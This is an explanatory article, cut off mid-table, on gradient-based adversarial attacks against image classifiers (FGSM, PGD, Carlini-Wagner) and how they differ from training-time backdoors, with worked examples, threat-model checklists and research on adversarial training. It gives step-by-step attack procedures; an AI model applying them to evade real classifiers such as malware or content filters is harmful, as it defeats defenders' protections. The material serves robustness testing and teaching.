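# FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, and how they differ from backdoors

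## Background: classifiers, gradients and what an attack must specify

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack slightly alter an input so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Researchers developed them on image classifiers between 2014 and 2017, and use them mainly to measure how easily a model fails. All three leave the model unchanged, whereas in a backdoor attack the attacker tampers with the model itself, usually during training, so that it later misbehaves whenever an input contains a particular pattern. Both kinds of attack can make a model mislabel a stop sign, but different tests reveal them.

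### From pixels to a loss, and back

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of h by w pixels has 3hw numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and attack code usually divides them by 255 to scale them to the range 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 3,072 numbers.

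A neural network passes this list through layers of learned weights and ends with one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses Z(x) for the logits of an image x, F(x) for the probabilities, and C(x) for the label, which is the class with the highest probability.

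Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and frog, and a picture of a cat produces the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the network labels the picture "cat". The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, which is about 0.42 in this example. If somebody changes the picture so that the logits become 1.4, 1.6 and 0.1, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.40, the loss rises to 0.91 and the label changes to "dog".

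Training and attacking both rely on the gradient of this loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight or pixel changes. Backpropagation computes the gradient for either. Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it. For a linear model with the score w·x, the gradient of the score with respect to the weights is the image x, and the gradient with respect to the image is the weight vector w. An attacker who knows w therefore knows which pixels to brighten, which to darken, and which matter most.

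Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both uses of the gradient into one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the set of weights, δ the change to the image, y the correct label, L the loss, and E the average over the data. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization trains the model on the attacked images.

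### Adversarial examples and backdoors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Making one for a trained model is called an evasion attack. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) describes barely visible changes to photographs that an image network had classified correctly. After the changes, the network labelled every one of them "ostrich".

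Some authors use the term "adversarial example" more broadly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) applies it to any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as a harmless image and however large the change. FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks produce adversarial examples in the narrower sense, by making a small change to a given input.

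A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a model during training or by altering the model afterwards. It appears when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern or condition the attacker has chosen. Otherwise the model works normally. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reproduces the standard example, in which a corrupted model reads a stop sign bearing the trigger as a speed-limit sign. Unlike an evasion attacker, who needs to control only the input, a backdoor attacker must also tamper with the model or its training. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data, although an attacker may also plant the backdoor through the training code or the model's parameters.

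### Two discoveries and two problems

People were evading learned classifiers well before deep networks became common. Biggio and Roli trace the research to 2004, when studies of spam filters showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get an email past a linear classifier while keeping it readable. In 2013, two groups with different aims introduced gradient attacks on more complicated models. They formulated the problem differently, and both formulations are still in use.

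*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) came from computer security. Its classifiers gave each file a score g(x), positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. The attacker starts from a malicious file and lowers g by gradient descent. If a step would take the file beyond a maximum distance from the original, the algorithm projects it back onto the edge of the permitted region. Biggio and colleagues pushed the score as low as the distance limit allowed instead of stopping when the label changed, because a defender could shift the threshold slightly and catch a file that had only just crossed the boundary.

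Their main test was a detector of malicious PDF files, with 500 malicious and 500 harmless documents. The detector represented each file as counts of about 100 keywords. Since removing objects from a PDF tends to corrupt it, the attack could only add keywords. Against a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes by a flat boundary), 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade detection. The neural networks in the same test appeared much harder to evade because their scores were nearly flat over large regions, which stalled the descent. The descent resumed when the attack also steered files towards the features of known harmless documents. In a smaller demonstration on handwritten digits, the method altered a "3" until the classifier read it as a "7", although it only weakly resembled a 7.

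Szegedy and colleagues were studying what image networks had learned, not security, when they looked for the smallest change that would move a picture into another class. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible. On handwritten digits, random noise heavy enough to make the images hard to read still left about half of them correctly classified, while much fainter adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero. The damage therefore depends on the direction of the change, and a random direction is rarely a harmful one.

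Their method is known as the L-BFGS attack, after the optimization algorithm inside it, which uses gradients together with a running estimate of how those gradients change. The problem they wanted to solve was to find the smallest change r for which the network gives x + r a chosen wrong label l, with all pixels staying between 0 and 1. A condition such as "the label must be l" is awkward for an optimizer, because the label jumps and has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

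minimize c|r| + loss(x + r, l), with x + r between 0 and 1

The loss here is measured against the wrong label l, so lowering it draws the image towards that class. The constant c sets the price of changing the image. If c is too high, the optimizer barely touches the picture and the label stays put; if it is too low, the attack succeeds with a larger change than necessary. An outer search tries different values of c and keeps the successful result with the smallest change. Each image thus needs many optimization runs, which made the attack slow. (Carlini and Wagner, restating the method, use the squared length of the change in place of |r|.)

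From these beginnings come the two standard forms of the problem. The fixed-budget form descends from the PDF work:

maximize L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. FGSM and PGD solve this problem approximately, FGSM with a single step and PGD with many. The minimum-distance form descends from the L-BFGS attack, and it is the one that the Carlini-Wagner attack solves:

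minimize ‖δ‖, subject to C(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

where t is the wrong class that the attacker wants.

Minimum-distance and fixed-budget attacks give closely related results. If the nearest adversarial example to an image lies at distance 0.02, an ideal fixed-budget attack succeeds at every ε of 0.02 or more and fails below it. A list of minimum distances for a whole test set therefore gives the accuracy at every budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack gives it only for the budget chosen. Biggio and Roli stress that the fixed-budget form has the advantage of matching a real attacker, who would use any remaining budget to make the error as confident as possible and has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works.

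No practical algorithm solves either form exactly for a deep network. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that average accuracy can be estimated from a sample of inputs, but finding the worst case requires a search that may miss it. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model has a weakness, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence of robustness. The attack may be poor, or there may be gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are useless to attackers although adversarial examples still exist.

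### Measuring the size of a change

Both problems need a definition of ‖δ‖, and three are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed. The table applies all three to a four-pixel greyscale image, with changes measured in steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

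| Change to the four pixels | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3, 0, −4, 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| +12, 0, 0, 0 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| +6, +6, +6, +6 | 6 | 12 | 4 |

An L∞ budget of 8 permits the first and last rows but not the middle one, while an L0 budget of one pixel permits only the middle one. The last two rows have the same L2 norm, although the middle row is a single bright dot and the last is a faint, even brightening. L0 is ambiguous for colour images because Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, while others count each changed value separately.

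The usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. The attacker may change all 3,072 colour values in an image, each by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. If every value changes by the full amount, the L2 length of the change is about 1.74. A budget in one norm therefore has no direct equivalent in another, and results for L∞ and L2 at 8/255 are not comparable.

The original argument for an L∞ budget was about precision. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they used an ε of 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest bit of the image encoding. But they used 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, reasoning that its pixels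 are in effect either ink or no ink and that people can still read the result. A budget of 8/255 is eight times the storage precision, so, like the MNIST budget, it rests on the claim that the picture still shows the same thing.

That claim holds for most images, but not all. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 74% accuracy under a strong set of attacks at 8/255, the best result at the time. They showed people the attacked images it misclassified. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy on attacked images would level off near 90%, because roughly one image in ten no longer fitted its original label. Perfect accuracy at 8/255 is therefore the wrong target, at least when the attacks are made against a model as robust as theirs.

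### Why use norms that match perception badly?

A deeper objection is that no pixel norm measures what people see. The 2022 paper *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* gives simple counterexamples. Rotating or shifting a picture slightly is almost invisible but produces a large distance in any of these norms, while a change with a small distance can remove an important edge.

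In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether these norms match what people notice. Participants strengthened a change to a photograph step by step until they could just notice it, and the analysis covered the 42 who passed the attention checks. In one comparison, both changes altered 288 red values in a picture of a cat, all by the same amount. One change scattered the altered values at random, and the other placed them around the eyes. Every norm of this family, including the three above, gives the two changes equal size at equal strength, so if the norms matched perception, people would have noticed both at the same step. Instead, the median was 62 steps for the scattered change and 37 for the one around the eyes. Participants had seen the original photograph, which a real inspector often has not, but this was true for both changes and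 so doesn't explain the difference. Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of those because other papers did.

There is no obvious replacement either. Researchers have trained similarity measures to agree with human judgement, but *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes can often reverse the results of these measures too.

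Gilmer and colleagues go further and question whether the change needs to be small at all. They describe most work on defences as "toy games" remote from any real threat. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past an automatic copyright filter, and can crop the video or re-film a television screen as long as the fight stays watchable. Other attackers may only need an input that doesn't look suspicious, or may face no constraint on its appearance.

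Carlini and colleagues concede in their reply that norm budgets represent real threats poorly. They defend these budgets because they are precise enough for two laboratories to test the same claim, and because a model that fails under a small norm budget will almost certainly also fail against less constrained attackers. This is a good argument for using norm budgets to expose weaknesses, but it does not support inferring that a model with a high score at 8/255 is safe in use.

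### What to write down before running an attack

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For the three attacks, six things need to be specified.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong class, or a chosen one | Any wrong class |
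| Access | What the attacker knows and can query | All weights and gradients |
| Norm | How to measure the change | L∞ |
| Budget | The largest change, and the pixel scale | 8/255, pixels from 0 to 1 |
| Data | Which images, and how many | The full CIFAR-10 test set |
| Success measure | What to count, and over which images | Accuracy on all attacked images |

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen class t. With a fixed budget, a targeted attack lowers the loss for t, and an untargeted one raises the loss for the correct class y. An untargeted minimum-distance attack requires only that C(x + δ) differ from y. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the target. Getting a cat image classified as a dog, for example, usually takes a smaller perturbation than getting it classified as a truck. Carlini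 and Wagner therefore report results for a randomly chosen target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Usage of these terms varies. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticizes papers for using the same word for different threat models, and NIST's taxonomy defines a white-box attack to include knowledge of the training data, which FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner do not need. All three are white-box attacks in their basic form because each needs the input gradient.

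An attacker without that gradient can often use a substitute model's gradient instead. He trains the substitute, attacks it, and tries the resulting examples on the real target. Szegedy and colleagues found that an adversarial example made on one model often fools another, even one with a different architecture or different training data, which is called transfer. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, attacks using a substitute trained on only 100 files, with labels obtained from the target, did nearly as well as attacks with full knowledge of the target. Keeping the weights secret is therefore a weak defence, and white-box tests are more informative.

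An attack's budget should be stated with the pixel scale it applies to. Goodfellow and colleagues rescaled the CIFAR-10 pixels before using an ε of 0.1, so that value is not directly comparable to today's 8/255, although it looks three times as large.

The choice of success measure also causes confusion. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an untargeted attack makes it misclassify 60 of those 90. Clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 30%. The attack success rate is 67% if it counts only the images the model originally classified correctly, and 70% if it also counts the ten it already misclassified. For a minimum-distance attack, the natural measure is the mean or median distance, with those ten images either counted as zeros or excluded. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against an increasing budget, because a model that looks better at one budget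 may look worse at another.

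## Running FGSM: one step along the sign of the gradient

FGSM solves the fixed-budget problem approximately, by treating the loss as a linear function of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the method, write J for the loss. For a small change δ to an image x with the correct label y,

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g·δ, where g = ∇x J(x, y)

The attacker cannot alter the first term, so the task is to make g·δ as large as possible without changing any pixel value by more than ε. The product g·δ is a sum with one term, gᵢδᵢ, for each pixel value, and an L∞ budget limits each δᵢ separately. Each term is largest when δᵢ is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where gᵢ is negative. This gives the whole attack in one line:

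x′ = x + ε·sign(∇x J(x, y))

Under the linear approximation, the step raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). The size of each gradient entry affects this increase, but only its sign affects the step.

To run the attack, the tester computes the loss for the correct label, backpropagates to the pixels, adds ε to each pixel with a positive gradient and subtracts ε from each with a negative one, then clips the results to the range 0 to 1. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, far fewer than the L-BFGS attack needs. If the code normalizes pixels before they enter the network, the tester must rescale ε to match.

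For a targeted attack, the step goes downhill on the loss for the wrong class t:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇x J(x, t))

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) often used the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability as the target class t. They also tried an L2 version, which adds ε·g/‖g‖₂. Under an L2 budget, the best step under a linear approximation makes the largest changes to the pixels with the largest gradients.

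The approximation is exact when the gradient is the same everywhere inside the box of permitted changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM is then certain to find the most damaging change. Most of the method's strengths and failures depend on how close to constant the gradient is inside the box.

### A four-pixel example

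Take a classifier that gives a four-pixel image the score s = w·x + b, with w = (4, −2, 2, −1) and b = −1. A positive score is correct for the image x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5), whose score is

s = 2.4 − 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.7

The usual loss for a two-class model of this kind is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), here about 0.40. Its gradient with respect to the image is −w/(1 + eˢ), or about (−1.33, 0.66, −0.66, 0.33). With ε = 0.1, FGSM lowers the first and third pixels by 0.1 and raises the other two by the same amount.

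| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Sign of the gradient | − | + | − | + | |
| Attacked image | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Effect on the score | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

The score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, and the classifier gets the image wrong. The smallest ε that reaches the boundary is therefore 0.7/9, or about 0.078. There are 16 ways to move every pixel up or down by 0.1, and this is the only one that makes the score negative. (An attack that minimizes L2 length, such as Carlini-Wagner, would change the first pixel most and the last one least.)

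The loss is curved, so it rises by 0.39 rather than the 0.30 that the linear approximation predicts. FGSM still finds the worst change in the box, because the score is linear and the loss always rises as the score falls.

### Why many tiny changes add up

In the example, each pixel changed by a sixth to a quarter of its value, which anyone would notice. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the changes can be far smaller in a real image because it has so many pixels. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the attack shifts its score by εmn. The shift grows in proportion to n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

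Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, each of magnitude 0.01. At a budget of 8/255, changing one pixel value can move the score by 0.0003, but changing all of them can move it by 0.96. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.017. For n pixel values, the attack moves the score about √n times as far as random noise of the same size, or about 55 times here.

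This argument does not settle how large the score was before the attack. If the scores of ordinary images also grew in proportion to n, extra pixels would give the attacker no advantage. But the argument does show that a model can be vulnerable without any unusual flaw. This was in dispute in 2014, when many people blamed the vulnerability of deep networks on their extreme nonlinearity. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers build them from linear or nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so an attack derived for a linear model should work on them too.

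The original results supported this. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier, a linear model with several classes, misclassified 99.9% of the FGSM examples. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1, measured on rescaled pixels. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the networks had no defenses and the MNIST attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full range from black to white.

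### What replaced the linear explanation

The success of FGSM shows that the gradient at x is useful over a distance ε, but not that linearity is the main reason adversarial examples exist. Experiments on ImageNet by Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the gradient quickly becomes less useful as the distance grows. FGSM at ε = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 76.8% to 40.7%, but raising ε to 16 only reduced it to 36.7%. If the loss had stayed linear over that distance, the longer step should have done much more damage. An iterative attack, which recomputes the gradient at each step, fooled the network on more than 99% of images.

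In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues give two reasons why local linearity doesn't fully explain adversarial examples. Some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation fails, and classifiers that are less linear are no more robust. They propose that the cause lies largely in the data. They define a feature as any function of the image that correlates with the label. A feature is robust if it still correlates after the worst permitted change to the image, and non-robust if an attacker can reverse the correlation. Ordinary training rewards both kinds equally, so networks come to depend on faint patterns that people don't notice.

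Their main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain such patterns. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly, until a standard network assigned it a chosen wrong class, and then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, a typical result looked like a dog labelled "cat". A second network, trained only on these images, classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the wrong classes were chosen at random. Guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the features a person would recognize pointed to the wrong class. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore carry information that is useful for classifying real images.

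This revises the linear account, but its arithmetic still holds. A faint change can have a large effect because many small contributions add up, and non-robust features explain why the network gave weight to those faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that such features explain every adversarial example, and they cite some that Preetum Nakkiran constructed without them.

More recent work again examines dimension and how networks store features. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), compares the same images at several resolutions and finds that higher resolution makes attacks easier. It also finds that images of each class cluster more tightly at higher resolution, contrary to the assumptions of most theories that derive adversarial examples from high-dimensional geometry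 alone. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), estimates the dimension of the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, while natural images of a class occupy about 20. A set that fills nearly all of the space passes close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, although this correlation doesn't establish causation.

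Other papers point to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that more superposition made small artificial models more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network they could show only the second effect, and only by an indirect measure. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Elimadi (2026) connects this work to that of Ilyas and colleagues in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* In his artificial data, 70 of 100 features were "non-robust", and an adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70. However, he had made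 them non-robust by giving them a thirtieth of the strength of the others, so the result is not surprising. Gorton and Lewis say that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted, and the papers of 2026 have not changed that.

### Training on FGSM examples

Because FGSM takes little compute, Goodfellow and colleagues could use it during training. Their loss counted each clean image and its FGSM version equally, and they recomputed the FGSM version at every step using the network's current weights. On MNIST, the maxout network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error on clean images also fell slightly. Training with random changes of the same size barely reduced the error on FGSM examples, which was still 86.2% for one such network.

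This training works as intended for a linear model. Attacking the four-pixel classifier lowers the score of a positive example by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training on attacked images requires the score to exceed this amount. A deep network can also lower the loss by making the single FGSM step harmless while other changes in the box remain harmful. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), recounts that researchers thought this kind of training protected against white-box attacks until others showed that the protection came from gradient masking.

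Kurakin and colleagues found that an ImageNet network trained on FGSM examples classified up to 88.7% of FGSM images correctly, compared with 76.6% of clean images. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the perturbation is so regular that a network can learn to recognize it. In the four-pixel classifier, for example, the attack adds the pattern (−, +, −, +) to every positive example and the opposite pattern to every negative one, so a network that detects the pattern can tell the label.

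Label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label, so Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the network's own prediction or a least-likely target instead. This corrects the measurement but does not make the network robust. A network trained on single-step, least-likely-class examples kept about 74% accuracy against the same attack at ε = 8, but only 3.0% when the attack took many steps. Label leaking hardly affected the original MNIST result, since Kurakin and colleagues found only 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. The 17.9% error rate is misleading instead because it measures resistance to only a single step.

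### Catastrophic overfitting

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) revived interest in FGSM training by showing that it could produce robust networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain FGSM training ended with 0% accuracy against PGD. Starting each step from a random point in the box raised this to 44%, and a slightly longer step raised it to 46%, after about 12 minutes of training. Training on seven-step PGD examples reached 51% but took 69 minutes. Lengthening the FGSM step to 16/255 brought accuracy back to 0%. The paper named this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which a network that has been growing more robust suddenly loses its resistance to everything except the attack used in training.

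Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one such collapse. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy against PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The gradient at an image also stopped resembling the gradients at nearby points. The network had lost the local linearity that FGSM depends on, so the gradient no longer led to the harmful changes.

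They also showed that the random start helps mainly because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations. When they stopped training early, plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with the random start, at 45.4% against 45.6%. Neither remedy works in general, and training with the random start and the recommended step still collapsed at a budget of 10/255. Their own method, GradAlign, penalizes gradients that point in different directions inside the box.

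Many other fixes have followed, including methods described in *SORA* (2026) that add more noise, adapt the step size or reuse perturbations from earlier in training. Researchers still dispute the cause of the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to the loss of features that several classes share. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare it to a backdoor. One of their collapsed networks classified 76.62% of FGSM examples correctly and none of the PGD examples. They argue that its FGSM perturbations contain a pattern for each class, which works like a trigger. This closely resembles label leaking. It is a backdoor only by analogy, because nobody planted the behaviour and the "trigger" leads to the correct answer.

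*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) documents a collapse in detail, using weights saved every 100 batches. Between two checkpoints, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved gradually from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, although about 70% of the robustness disappeared. This suggests that training does not push the network back because the loss barely changes.

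To prevent collapse, Pan checks accuracy against PGD after every pass through the data and resets the weights to their running average when that accuracy drops. With a training method designed for the purpose, the reset prevented collapse in every run on CIFAR-10, whereas half of the runs without it collapsed. The reset does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too. It also needs a multi-step attack to detect collapse, and a weak one can miss it. In Pan's experiments, accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse.

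### When to use FGSM

FGSM is still a sensible first check because it takes only seconds. If a model misclassifies most FGSM examples at the stated budget, it is not robust, and a stronger attack can only lower its accuracy further. If accuracy on FGSM examples instead exceeds clean accuracy, the likely causes are label leaking, catastrophic overfitting or a mistake in the code.

FGSM also suits teaching because students can work through every step by hand. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026), a study designed for students, ran FGSM and 20-step PGD on a small MNIST network with 98.63% clean accuracy.

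| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% | 9.5 |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% | 27.7 |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% | 21.9 |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.3 |

The two attacks give nearly the same results at small budgets, where the linear approximation is good, and at the largest budgets, where almost any attack succeeds. At budgets in between, FGSM can overstate a model's robustness by a factor of almost two or more.

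People sometimes also recommend FGSM for transfer attacks. Kurakin and colleagues found that 56% of the FGSM examples that fooled one ImageNet network also fooled another with the same architecture, against 46% for a basic iterative attack. But the iterative attack fooled the first network more often, so the second network's error rate across all attacked images was almost the same, 52% for FGSM and 51% for the iterative attack.

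Withstanding FGSM is weak evidence that a model is robust, because the attack tests only one point in the box. For a CIFAR-10 image, the box has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and FGSM picks one using the gradient at the centre. If the gradient changes direction between the centre and that corner, FGSM may miss a more harmful corner, so a search has to recompute the gradient as it moves, as PGD does.

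## Running PGD: many small steps inside a fixed budget

PGD replaces FGSM's single jump with many short steps inside the same box. Each step is

xₖ₊₁ = clip(Π(xₖ + α·sign(∇x L(xₖ, y))))

where α is the step size, Π returns the image to the box of permitted changes around the original, and clip keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. If the attack starts at the original image and takes one step with α = ε, it is FGSM.

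### The algorithm line by line

The tester chooses a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps K and a number of runs R, then does the following for each image x with correct label y.

1. Draw a random number between −ε and ε for every pixel value, add it to x, and clip the result to the range 0 to 1. This gives the starting point x₀.
2. Run the current image through the network and backpropagate the loss to the pixels.
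3. Add α to each pixel value with a positive gradient and subtract α from each with a negative one.
4. Project the result onto the box by setting any value above x + ε to x + ε and any value below x − ε to x − ε.
5. Clip every value to the range 0 to 1.
6. If the network now gives a wrong label, save the image and stop.
7. Otherwise go back to line 2, until the run has taken K steps.
8. If the whole run has failed, go back to line 1 and draw a new starting point, up to R runs in total.

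An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly at every step of every run. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses this rule. A tester who wants the most damaging image, rather than any misclassified one, lets each run finish and keeps the image with the highest loss.

Lines 4 and 5 are simple because an L∞ budget limits each pixel value separately. *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025), a defence paper, still uses FGSM and PGD as its tests. It carries out both lines by limiting each value to an interval. For a pixel value of 0.98 and a budget of 8/255, the interval runs from 0.949 to 1. Under an L2 budget, line 3 instead moves the image by α in the direction of the gradient, and line 4 shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer.

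The sign in line 3 also makes α easier to choose, which is why Mądry and colleagues used it. Raw gradients vary greatly in size between images and networks, but a signed step moves every pixel by exactly α unless its gradient is zero.

PGD takes much more computing time than FGSM. With 20 runs of 100 steps each, PGD needs about 2,000 forward and backward passes for an image on which every run fails, while FGSM needs one of each.

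### From the basic iterative method to PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the iterative version of FGSM in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They found that many adversarial images still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them. Their "basic iterative method" starts at the original image, with no random offset, and changes each pixel by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale at every step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. This rule of thumb was meant to allow enough steps for the change to reach the edge of the box without making the experiments too slow.

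On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the method did more damage than FGSM at every budget below 48. FGSM overtook it only at larger budgets, where the noise also began to make the pictures unrecognizable to people.

Mądry and colleagues pointed out a year later that this method is essentially projected gradient descent, a standard algorithm for optimization under constraints. (The attack increases the loss, so strictly speaking it performs descent on the negative loss.) Biggio and colleagues had used the same combination of gradient steps and projection on PDF files in 2013. Mądry and colleagues added the random start, the restarts, and the argument that such an attack is strong enough to train against. Carlini and colleagues call the basic iterative method and PGD nearly identical apart from the starting point, so testing with both adds little to testing with one.

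### An example where FGSM fails

Suppose that only one pixel matters, and that changing it by u makes the correct class lead by

s(u) = 10·|u − 0.05| − 0.2

The classifier is right while the lead s is positive, and the budget is ε = 0.1. At the original image, u is 0 and the lead is 0.3. The lead falls at first as u increases, so FGSM raises the pixel by the full 0.1. But the lead reaches its minimum at u = 0.05 and then rises, returning to 0.3 at u = 0.1, so the attack does not reduce it.

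Starting at u = 0 with steps of 0.025, PGD moves first to u = 0.025, where the lead is 0.05, and then to u = 0.05, where the lead is −0.2 and the classifier is wrong. FGSM missed the adversarial examples between u = 0.03 and u = 0.07 because its single step went past them.

The same example also shows how PGD can fail.

| Step size | Steps | Values of u | Lead at the end | Lowest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
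| 0.1 | 4 | 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.04, 0.08, 0.04, 0.08 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.025 | 2 | 0.025, 0.05 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.002 | 10 | 0.002, 0.004, … 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

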